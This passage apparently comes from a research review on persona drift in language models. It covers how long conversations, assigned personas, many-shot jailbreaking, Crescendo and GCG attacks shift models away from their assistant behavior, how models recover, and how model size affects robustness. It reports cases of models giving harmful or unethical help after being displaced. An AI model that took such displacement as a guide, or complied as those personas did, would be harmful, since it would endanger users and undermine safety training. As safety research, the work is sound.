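| Pure accumulation | 61% | 11% |

The regression therefore can't rule out accumulation. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each user message depends on the conversation before it. A better test would insert a message that doesn't, such as a coding question in the twelfth turn of a therapy-like conversation. The model would return to the assistant range immediately if earlier turns had no lasting effect, and would stay where it was if displacement purely accumulated.

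The regression is more informative about which messages are associated with drift. The models stayed near the assistant after requests for a defined task, technical explanations, editing or practical advice. They were further from it after users pressed the model to reflect on its own workings, demanded descriptions of its experience, asked for a particular literary voice or disclosed emotional vulnerability. The number of turns is therefore as poor a measure of pressure here as in deliberate escalation.

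### Long coding sessions

Fifteen turns is short compared with the sessions of current coding agents, which can run for thousands of steps. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, collected 57 real agent sessions from 29 volunteers, mostly software work. At several points in a session, they copied it, asked the copy a question such as which programming language it liked best, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler with the same length and turn structure.

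Researchers tested 23 models on one session of 1,242 user turns, using a judge that rated answers from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). Seventeen models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real session than after the filler. In a typical change, a model named a favorite language instead of saying it had no preferences. This is a fairly mild departure, and some people wouldn't count it as one.

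In the full set of sessions, the change was already present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Shuffled text from the same session and text from an unrelated session had similar effects, so the cause seems to be agent work in general. Compaction, in which the software replaces older history with a summary, made almost no difference on average across 169 occurrences.

The size of the change is uncertain because it depends on the judge. For Claude Sonnet 5, the main judge's scores fell by an average of 0.165 points across all sessions, but the five judges in a later check disagreed even on the direction of the change. Answers to questions about identity stayed near the top of the scale. These results are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who also found slight drift in coding. The model's tone and stated preferences may change while it still identifies as the assistant.

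Ding and colleagues restored the assistant's tone with a single exchange of about 78 tokens. But that exchange included a statement that the model had no aesthetic preferences, which practically answers some of the test questions. Restating the instructions raised the scores just as much. The assistant's usual tone is evidently easy to recover, but this doesn't show that its refusals would be as easy to recover after a harmful conversation.

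### Drift from an assigned persona

Researchers also use "persona drift" to mean that a model gradually stops playing a character assigned by a developer's prompt. A model told to be a vampire, for example, may drift toward the trained assistant. Because this can be the opposite of drifting away from the assistant, a study of one kind of drift can't simply be counted as evidence about the other.

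An early study by Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, had two copies of Llama 2 70B chat talk to each other under different system prompts. Some prompts assigned a character, and others gave simpler instructions, such as answering in French. At each of eight rounds, the researchers replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score whether the answer followed the system prompt. Average compliance across 200 conversations fell steadily over the eight rounds.

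The models also began to follow the other copy's instructions, which they could only infer from its messages. A model that drifts from an assigned persona may therefore end up imitating whoever it is talking to instead of returning to the default assistant.

Li and colleagues suggest that the system prompt loses influence because the model attends less to it. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly constant during each reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This shows only that attention and compliance decline together, but a method that boosted attention to the system prompt did improve compliance.

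*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of a return to the assistant. The researchers gave seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the roles of eight fictional characters in conversations of more than 100 rounds. In some, the user interviewed the character. In others, the user asked for ordinary help with things like recipes and travel plans. The researchers cut each conversation at ten points and asked the model the same test questions after each cut.

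As the conversations went on, the models played their characters less faithfully, especially when the user wanted ordinary help. Their scores on a personality questionnaire moved towards those of the same model without a character. At the start, the characters complied with more harmful requests than the default assistant did, but this difference shrank as the models refused more often. The instruction to play the character remained in the system prompt throughout, and no conversation exceeded the context window.

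This suggests that the effect of a persona instruction can wear off, at least when ordinary conversation follows it. But after the interviews, the models also refused harmless requests more often, so some of the increase in refusals may be general caution rather than a recovery of the assistant's judgment.

Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, removed the persona instruction altogether. The study began with an accident involving Paul, a personal agent built on Claude Opus 4.5. Because of a software fault, the agent received its persona in the system prompt only at the start of a session, so on later turns it had the conversation history but not the persona instruction. After some automated "heartbeat" messages, which prompt an agent to check for new tasks, it began to refer to Paul as someone else.

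Fraile Navarro then deliberately recreated the fault. At least one sign of failure appeared in 37 of 40 sessions without the persona instruction, and in none of 20 with the instruction on every turn. All ten sessions failed after one heartbeat, and adding more, up to 15, didn't make failure more likely. But when a lively conversation with a person replaced the heartbeat, none of 20 sessions without the instruction showed a visible change of identity. When Fraile Navarro restored the instruction, the agent spoke as Paul again in all ten sessions of one test.

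The change could also be hard to notice. Some agents resumed normal conversation after a user contradicted them, but when asked who was speaking, only 1 of 18 still identified primarily as Paul, compared with 17 of 17 with the instruction in place. A normal-looking conversation is therefore weak evidence that the original persona has returned, and this could also be true of the default assistant. The agents that stopped being Paul called themselves Claude, the model's trained identity. However, the coding software's system prompt was also still in place, so training may not be the only reason they used that name.

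### When and how to intervene

Since assigned personas fade, developers may want to reinforce them during a conversation. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) compared ways of doing this in 1,200 conversations. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models played students with ADHD describing their school day to a friend. Every four turns, four models scored the student's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reinforcement, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6 over 28 turns.

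| Intervention | Timing | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|
| Short reminder of the persona | Fixed schedule | 22% |
| Short reminder of the persona | When drift was detected | 27% |
| Full persona description | Fixed schedule | 35% |
| Full persona description | When drift was detected | 38% |
| New instruction about the specific behavior that had drifted | When drift was detected | 87% |

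Intervening only after drift was detected had no clear advantage over intervening on a fixed schedule, even though it usually led to more interventions. Leins and colleagues point out that detection comes late by design, because the score has to change noticeably before it triggers an intervention.

The content of the intervention seems to matter much more, but the 87% figure probably overstates how well the best method works. A separate model wrote those instructions after seeing the judges' scores for each symptom, and the researchers then measured success on the same scale, so each instruction was in effect written to improve those scores. They also didn't try this method on a fixed schedule, so the effects of its timing and content can't be fully separated.

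The effect of each intervention was short-lived. The intervention text stayed in the context for only one reply, and under the fixed schedules, scores fell by about 5 points between checkpoints when there was no intervention but barely changed when there was one. The 5-point average includes the steep decline at the start, so it somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Nobody seems to have compared intervention timings in this way for drift away from the default assistant, where the correction would presumably have to counteract an emotional conversation rather than a neutral one.

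### Where do models settle when they talk to each other?

If the assistant persona is a basin, a conversation that nobody steers should tend to end there. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for stable end-states in 20-turn debates between models on 20 controversial topics. They converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted the average for the topic. When a model debated a copy of itself, its replies moved into a region characteristic of that model. The regions also differed between models when the researchers assigned neutral roles instead of opposing ones.

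When different models talked to each other, they moved out of these regions and towards their partners'. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 moved 27% of the way and GPT-4.1 nano moved 67%. Claude's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude does. So how far a model departs from its usual behavior depends on its partner as well as on the length of the conversation.

These regions aren't necessarily the default assistant. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier report by Anthropic that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk, usually moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanging symbols. Lu and colleagues found that a model drifts when it reflects on its own nature, and two copies of a model may often prompt each other to do so. A person who keeps asking for practical help would instead keep the model close to its assistant persona.

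Ko and Geiping also showed only where conversations end up. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state to which a system returns after a small disturbance. Testing for one would require pushing a model out of its region and then seeing whether it returns on its own.

### What happens when the pressure stops?

Lu and colleagues describe one case in which the assistant returned. They instructed Qwen 3 32B to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its position moved far from the assistant's normal range. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations and practical advice moved it back. After enough of these requests, Qwen was in the normal range again, although the persona instruction was still in its context. It had consistently given unethical help before, but it now refused to help with a fake passport in half of the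 samples.

The return took several turns, which suggests that earlier text still had some influence. It was also incomplete, because a default assistant would refuse the passport request much more than half the time. But this is a single conversation, and the passport request had little to do with the broker's role. The role may have made the model less willing to help with passports than with trading, whatever its position on the axis.

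*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) tested recovery on a much larger scale, but with factual answers instead of personas. A simulated user argued with growing insistence for a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then withdrew the claim or asked the model to ignore it. Shnaidman compared the probability of the wrong answer after this last message with its probability in a clean context, using seven small open models and 500 questions from each of two benchmarks.

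After an ordinary request to start afresh, the wrong answer was still about 30 percentage points more likely than before the pressure, averaged over all models and questions. The results varied widely. For Qwen 2.5 7B on one benchmark, the probability rose from 10% to 93% under pressure and returned to 11% after the request. For Mistral 7B on the other, it rose from 9% to 92% and fell only to 75%. By a strict standard, asking for a reset fully restored normal behavior in only 2 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark, while deleting the conversation restored it in all 14.

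The success of full deletion is no surprise, but the partial deletions are more informative. In five of the combinations where much of the effect remained, Shnaidman removed the user's pressure in stages, beginning with the most insistent message:

| Pressure left in the context | Increase in the probability of the wrong answer, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All of it | 46 |
| All but the strongest message | 41 |
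| Only the weakest message | 28 |
| None | 0 |

Keeping only the mildest suggestion preserved about 60% of the full effect, so shortening the history may help little if some of the pressure remains. Neutral conversation of similar length had no such effect, so length wasn't the cause. But the history also contained the model's own wrong answers, and Shnaidman couldn't separate their influence from the user's.

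A smaller test in *Layered Mutability* (2026) is closer to a test of character. It changed an agent's description of itself, let the agent accumulate 50 memories under the new description, and then restored the original. Afterward, Claude Haiku 4.5's answers were further from normal than when only the description had been changed. The memories may have preserved the new character, but this model's answers may also shift whenever its context changes.

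### Is leaving easier than returning?

In the 2023 essay *The Waluigi Effect*, Cleo Nardo argued that a good persona is easier to displace than to restore. The essay treats the model's answers as evidence about the character it is playing. One harmful answer is strong evidence of a bad character, since a good character has little reason to behave badly. A harmless answer is only weak evidence that the character is good, because a bad one could be pretending.

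Bayes' theorem shows how large this asymmetry could be. Suppose that a good assistant gives a harmful answer one time in 1,000, and a bad character who usually hides gives one a tenth of the time. A single harmful answer then multiplies the odds of the bad character by 100, while each harmless answer lowers them by only about 10%, so it would take about 44 harmless answers to cancel the harmful one. The asymmetry depends mostly on how well the bad character hides. If it gives harmful answers nine times out of ten, three harmless answers are enough to cancel a harmful one.

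The evidence so far gives little support to the strong version of this claim. The refusals that Anil and colleagues added to their attack prompts seemed to cancel harmful examples roughly one for one, far from 44 to one. The characters that Luz de Araujo and colleagues assigned faded over ordinary conversation, even though the instruction to play them remained in place. But those characters were openly assigned, so under Nardo's argument we would expect a fairly easy return to the assistant.

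The refusal data of Simhi and colleagues allow another rough test. Models that had just answered a question still refused the next one about a third of the time. If one lapse permanently brought out a bad character, they would almost never refuse again. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 showed broadly similar patterns of carryover. This doesn't show that returning to the assistant persona is easier than leaving it, because any model that refuses most of the questions in a dataset will often refuse one right after answering another.

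Shnaidman's results look more favorable to Nardo's view, since wrong answers often persisted after the user withdrew the claim. However, the user applied pressure over several turns and withdrew the claim in a single message, so some of the effect could remain even if the process were symmetrical. The results also concern facts, and a model can accept a false claim without changing character.

No published experiment seems to have fairly compared how hard it is to displace the assistant persona with how hard it is to restore it. An experiment could do this with two fixed sets of exchanges, one in which an assistant complies with harmful requests and one in which it behaves normally. The displacement test would start with 64 normal exchanges and add harmful ones, while the restoration test would start with 64 harmful exchanges and add normal ones. Both tests should start with the same amount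 of text, because restoring the persona after a long history would otherwise look harder than displacing it from an empty context.

After each addition, the experimenter would test separate copies of the conversation with a harmful request, a harmless question that reveals character, and a question about the model's name. Some of the normal exchanges should contain refusals and others only everyday help, to show whether the assistant returns by itself or needs a reminder of its limits. A third version could also test ordinary drift by replacing the harmful and normal examples with emotional and practical conversations.

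The main result would be how many added exchanges it takes, in each direction, to move the response halfway between its two starting levels. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) suggests a second measure, the area between the outward and return curves. Its agents had an artificial mood programmed to change slowly, so their curves differed by design, but the same calculation would work here. If both directions took the same number of exchanges, the model would only be giving extra weight to recent text. A return that took many more exchanges would be good evidence for Nardo's claim.

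## Are larger models easier or harder to displace?

Developers often release a model in several sizes and build larger ones over time, so it matters whether larger models, meaning those with more parameters (weights), resist in-context pressure better. A larger model may learn its safety training more thoroughly, which would make harmful answers rarer when the prompt contains few examples. But larger models also tend to learn more from the examples in a prompt, including harmful ones, which could make them easier to displace.

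### Two curves that cross

Both arguments can be right about the same pair of models, since the first concerns the intercept of the power law and the second its exponent. Suppose that a small model has C = 4 and an exponent of 0.3, while a large one has C = 8 and an exponent of 0.5. These numbers are invented, the floor is zero, and the harmful answer is a single word. The two curves cross where

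4·n^(−0.3) = 8·n^(−0.5)

Rearranging gives n^0.2 = 2, so n = 32.

| Shots | Probability of the harmful answer, small model | Probability of the harmful answer, large model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 8 | 12% | 6% |
| 32 | 24% | 24% |
| 128 | 39% | 49% |
| 512 | 54% | 70% |

At one shot, the large model is about 55 times less likely than the small model to give the harmful answer. It also takes about 12 shots to reach a rate of 10%, compared with 6 for the small model. But its half-dose is only about 133 shots, compared with about 345 for the small model. Comparing only the exponents would make the large model look weaker, while a safety test with a handful of shots would make it look stronger.

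### Sizes within the Claude 2.0 family

Anil and colleagues compared five models of different sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, which they label "tiny" to "huge" without giving parameter counts. All five had gone through reinforcement learning after pre-training. When they fitted a power law to each model, the larger models tended to have larger exponents and to need fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. They call this worrying because it suggests that many-shot jailbreaking will become more effective as models grow.

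The published curves probably come from yes-or-no personality questions, because their negative log-likelihoods (NLLs) lie between about 0.1 and 1, whereas the prepared insults in the same paper have values above 100. The text refers to an appendix for the results on insults, but that appendix shows the psychopathy questions. If the curves do come from personality questions, the comparison between model sizes measures something close to a change of character. The paper contains no such comparison for the malicious requests, which are more dangerous.

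### A joint law for examples and size

In an appendix, Anil and colleagues tried to describe the effects of examples and size with one formula. They used an older family of models, with up to 52 billion parameters, and proposed

NLL = C₁·(1 + n/n_c)^(−α₁) + C₂·(1 + N/N_c)^(−α₂)

where n is the number of shots and N is the number of parameters. The first term is the bounded power law and doesn't depend on size. The second term shrinks as the model grows and takes the place of the floor K. Under this law, models of every size learn from examples at the same rate, and a larger model simply has a lower floor.

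The joint law fit the results well on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. It failed on the psychopathy questions.

The joint law separates two claims about larger models, that they need fewer examples and that they learn faster from them. The first can be true without the second. For instance, suppose examples contribute 4·n^(−0.5) to the NLL in both a small and a large model, and the floor is 0.5 in the small model and 0.1 in the large one. The half-dose is then about 430 shots for the small model and 45 for the large one, although the exponent is the same.

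A straight line on log-log axes would also misrepresent these two invented models. Between 4 and 64 shots, the NLL falls from 2.5 to 1.0 in the small model and from 2.1 to 0.6 in the large one. Lines through these points give exponents of 0.33 and 0.45, so the large model seems to learn faster only because its floor is lower. If the fits to the Claude 2.0 family assumed a floor of zero, different floors could also explain some of the reported difference in exponents.

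However, the joint law failed on the psychopathy questions, the only one of the three datasets related to the assistant persona. Anil and colleagues don't describe how it failed. The exponent may depend on model size for these questions, which would support the original claim.

The same appendix shows how model size and the number of examples can substitute for each other on the psychopathy questions, but only for NLLs of 0.5 and below, which correspond to probabilities of about 61% and above for the malign answer. A model that answered at random would give the malign answer half the time. The plots therefore show how a model moves from a slight preference for malign answers to near certainty, and provide little evidence about how it loses its original preference.

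There is decent evidence, from one developer, that larger models need fewer examples to start giving malign answers to a questionnaire, but the evidence that they learn faster is weaker.

For harmful requests, Kim and colleagues found no consistent effect of model size. When harmful examples filled the context window, Llama 3.1 70B was far more vulnerable than Llama 3.1 8B, but Qwen 2.5 14B resisted better than Qwen 2.5 7B.

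Fitted curves can't easily resolve this disagreement, because they describe harmful requests poorly. When Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian law to Llama models of four sizes, its average error on the personality questions was at most about 6% of the mean probability. On the harmful requests, the error was 55% for the 1B model, 81% for the 3B model, 19% for the 8B model and 35% for the 405B model. Estimates of the prior or the learning rate from such fits would be too uncertain to compare model sizes.

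### How much training does each size need?

Model size may also affect how much post-training it takes to reach a given level of resistance. Arora and colleagues fine-tuned toy models of different sizes on one of five random processes. The models' prior shifted abruptly towards that process once the amount of fine-tuning passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models.

If chat models behave in the same way, giving every model size the same amount of safety training will leave larger models with a higher prior for harmful behaviour, and therefore a lower half-dose. Their half-dose could be lower still because longer examples raised the efficiency coefficient (how much of the evidence in each example a model uses) most in larger models.

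It is less clear whether larger models also need more training before they lose knowledge of the other processes. According to a caption in the paper, larger models lose this knowledge more slowly, but according to the main text, the loss began after about the same amount of training at every size.

In the toy experiment, Arora and colleagues gave every model the same computing budget for pre-training. Small models need less computation for each pass through the data, so a 3-layer model made 27 passes and a 16-layer model made 5. When the researchers instead gave every model the same number of passes, the small ones were undertrained, and fine-tuning changed their knowledge much faster than that of the large ones. The researchers attribute most of that gap to the undertraining. Giving models "the same training" can therefore mean using the same data or the same amount of computation, and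 the choice affects the result.

These models are all tiny, and the ones that could learn from examples covered only about a fivefold range in size, from 22 million to 114 million parameters. The trend may not extend to models thousands of times larger.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports a nearly opposite pattern over a wider range of model sizes. The researchers fine-tuned models from the Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 families to classify texts, for example as spam or not, and attacked them by adding a short string of tokens that caused mistakes. When the researchers trained these models on the attacks, the larger ones needed fewer examples to become resistant, but their training took more computation because a large model uses more to process each example.

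The two studies may disagree because Howe and colleagues trained their models on the attack itself, whereas Arora and colleagues only gave theirs more data of the favoured kind. Ordinary safety training probably includes some of each.

Howe and colleagues found no reliable effect of size among models that had not been trained against the attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million.

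In tests with harmful questions, larger instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models were consistently more resistant than smaller ones. These models had all received safety training, and the proposed explanation is that the larger ones learned more from it. If so, size would help only in combination with safety training.

A newer test of the same family, *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), is less encouraging. It measured how much computation it takes to get harmful answers from the instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Its results agree with earlier findings that size alone does not consistently improve robustness. Both tests used GCG, an attack that automatically searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. But *Risk Under Pressure* also used a second attack, and the two tests took their harmful questions from different benchmarks, so it is unclear why their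 conclusions differ.

The attacks used by Howe and colleagues do not measure displacement of the persona. Some of the models they attacked were spam classifiers, which have no assistant persona to lose. Marks and colleagues argue that even a model that complies because of a string of odd tokens may still be enacting the assistant, but badly.

### Overriding what a model has learned

A separate line of research tests whether examples in a prompt can make a model act against its prior knowledge. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models examples with the wrong labels, such as film reviews with "positive" and "negative" swapped. Each prompt contained 16 examples per label, and the researchers varied the share of swapped labels from 0% to 100%. They scored the models' answers against the correct labels, so a model that fully adopted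 the swapped labels would score 0%, and one that only became confused would score about 50%.

The small models mostly stayed at or above 50%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the large models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the swapped labels more than three quarters of the time. Wei and colleagues conclude that models gain the ability to override prior knowledge only at large scale. This is surprising because a larger model presumably has stronger prior knowledge to overcome.

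Part of the evidence is circular, because Wei and colleagues count the largest GPT-3 model, with about 175 billion parameters, as small on the grounds that it behaved like the smaller ones. OpenAI had also not disclosed the sizes of some of the other models. Google's three PaLM models (8, 62 and 540 billion parameters) allow a cleaner comparison because they had the same training data and procedure, and they showed the same trend.

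Training mattered about as much as size. With all labels swapped, accuracy in the PaLM models fell as low as 31%, but the instruction-tuned versions of the same models did no worse than guessing. Instruction tuning made the models rely more on their prior knowledge, but it also made them better at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", where there was no prior knowledge to overcome. This resembles a higher intercept without a lower exponent, the pattern that Anil and colleagues found in ordinary safety training.

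Another kind of fine-tuning can reverse the effect. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on examples whose labels were arbitrary symbols. At every size tested, these models followed swapped labels much better than the instruction-tuned ones, even though their training included no swapped labels. A model's size therefore doesn't determine how readily it gives up a learned answer.

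Small models still struggle with this task in more recent tests. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), their answers matched the swapped labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is close to chance. But Bigelow and colleagues also obtained their S-shaped curves on a label-swapping task, using small chat models and up to 128 examples. Small models that seem unable to do the task with 32 examples may therefore just have a larger half-dose.

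None of this work measures a persona, but the comparison is still useful because following swapped labels and following harmful examples both require a model to give text in its prompt more weight than its training. Swapped labels contradict what the model has learned about language, while harmful examples contradict how it has learned to behave.

### Identity drift in friendly conversations

Among comparisons of model sizes, *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to measuring persona displacement, though it involves no attack. The researchers ran 20 conversations with each of nine models, in which pairs of agents with no assigned persona discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death. After 12, 24 and 36 themes, the models answered 14 psychological questionnaires with 40 scales in total. The researchers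 counted a scale as stable if its scores showed no statistically significant change.

They conclude that larger models drift more. The table shows the number of stable scales for the models whose sizes are public:

| Model | Personality (of 12) | Interpersonal relationships (of 17) | All scales (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 15 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 | 7 |
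| Mixtral 8x7B | 7 | 16 | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 11 | 8 | 20 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 11 | 3 | 16 |

In all three families, the smallest model had the most stable scales. But nearly all of the difference between the smallest model and the next size up came from the scales on interpersonal relationships. Some of these measure how the model sees its conversation partner, which one would expect to change during a friendly conversation. In every family, the two sizes had the same number of stable personality scales. Only Llama 3.1 405B had fewer, and it had slightly more stable scales overall than the 70B model.

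Counting statistically significant changes is also a poor way to compare models. A real change is harder to detect when a model's answers vary a lot between conversations, so an erratic model can appear stable. Comparing the sizes of the changes would avoid this problem.

In the conversations, the small models often declined to discuss a theme because they were AIs, or explained the concept instead of answering personally. Larger models more often invented memories and feelings for themselves, then built on these inventions in later answers. Choi and colleagues think the invented details caused the drift.

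The small models therefore stayed closer to the assistant persona by the definition used here. This could mean that they were more resistant to displacement, or only that they were worse at conversation and so less able to play another character. The invented details are not strong evidence of a new character, since an assistant can speak as though it were human while otherwise behaving normally.

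Size was not decisive even here. When Choi and colleagues assigned a persona to Llama 3.1 405B, the number of stable scales rose from 7 to between 10 and 16, depending on the type of persona. Assigning a persona made little difference to GPT-4o, which had 5 stable scales without one and between 2 and 6 with one.

### The attacker's capability

A many-shot prompt contains the same examples whichever model receives it, but in an escalating conversation another model often writes the requests, so the pressure depends partly on that model's skill. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models, using attacks that imitate human testers. More capable models were better attackers, and attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker.

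These results suggest that the capability gap between attacker and target predicts an attack's success better than the target's capability alone. More capable models will resist better against a fixed attacker, but much of that advantage could disappear if the attacker improves along with the target, because the gap stays the same. A developer who tests a new model with last year's attacker could therefore overestimate the model's resistance.

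This also helps reconcile the capability-gap result with the many-shot results. A more capable target may recognise a clumsy attempt to manipulate it and still learn more from a hundred fixed examples than a weaker model would. But the study measured whether attacks succeeded, so it doesn't show whether the targets changed character.

The gap doesn't explain every result. In MT-JailBench, the Crescendo attack succeeded more often against Llama 3 70B than against Llama 3 8B. The difference is probably too large to be due to chance, and with a fixed attacker, one would expect the attack to succeed less often against the larger model.

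Part of the reason may be that harmful answers require competence. If a judge counts only complete and useful answers as harmful, it will score a small model as safe when the model tries to comply and fails. Howe and colleagues faced the reverse problem, because some models gave wrong or unsafe responses before any attack. They therefore counted only cases that a model had handled correctly before the attack. Tests of larger models need a similar control, such as measuring how often a version of each model without safety training can produce the harmful answer.

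### What changes along with size

The comparisons above differ in how well they isolate the effect of size:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What may have changed along with size |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM models, Wei and colleagues | Training data and procedure | Capability |
| Toy models, Arora and colleagues | Source of the data and computing budget | Number of passes through the data |
| Pythia models, Howe and colleagues | Pre-training data and general design | Capability |
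| Claude 2.0 family, Anil and colleagues | Use of reinforcement learning | Amount of that training |
| Instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models, *Risk Under Pressure* | Model family | Details of post-training |

The first three comparisons control training best, but none of them tests an assistant persona. The last two use models that developers had trained as assistants. Qwen's developer has not published its pre-training data, and Howe and colleagues suspect that the large share of that data written by larger models reduces the differences between sizes.

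Comparisons across generations are even harder to interpret. In MT-JailBench, Crescendo succeeded about a third as often against GPT-5 as against GPT-4o. This is good evidence that GPT-5 resists the attack better, but not that size is the reason, because OpenAI has not disclosed the size of either model and GPT-5 also has newer safety training and greater capability.

The relationship between size and capability also changes over time, since a new small model can outperform an older large one. If models learn faster from examples because they are more capable, a small model released today may be as easy to displace with a long prompt as a much larger one from 2023. Parameter count would then be a poor predictor of a model's half-dose.

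The effect of context window length is easier to separate from that of model size, because the window limits the dose without changing the curve. Suppose two models both have the curve of the invented large model above, with a half-dose of 133 shots, and each example takes 340 tokens. A context window of 32,000 tokens holds about 94 examples, which raise the probability of the harmful answer to 44%. A window of 128,000 tokens holds about 376, which raise it to 66%. A test that filled each window would make the second model look less resistant, although both models respond identically to any prompt that fits in both windows.
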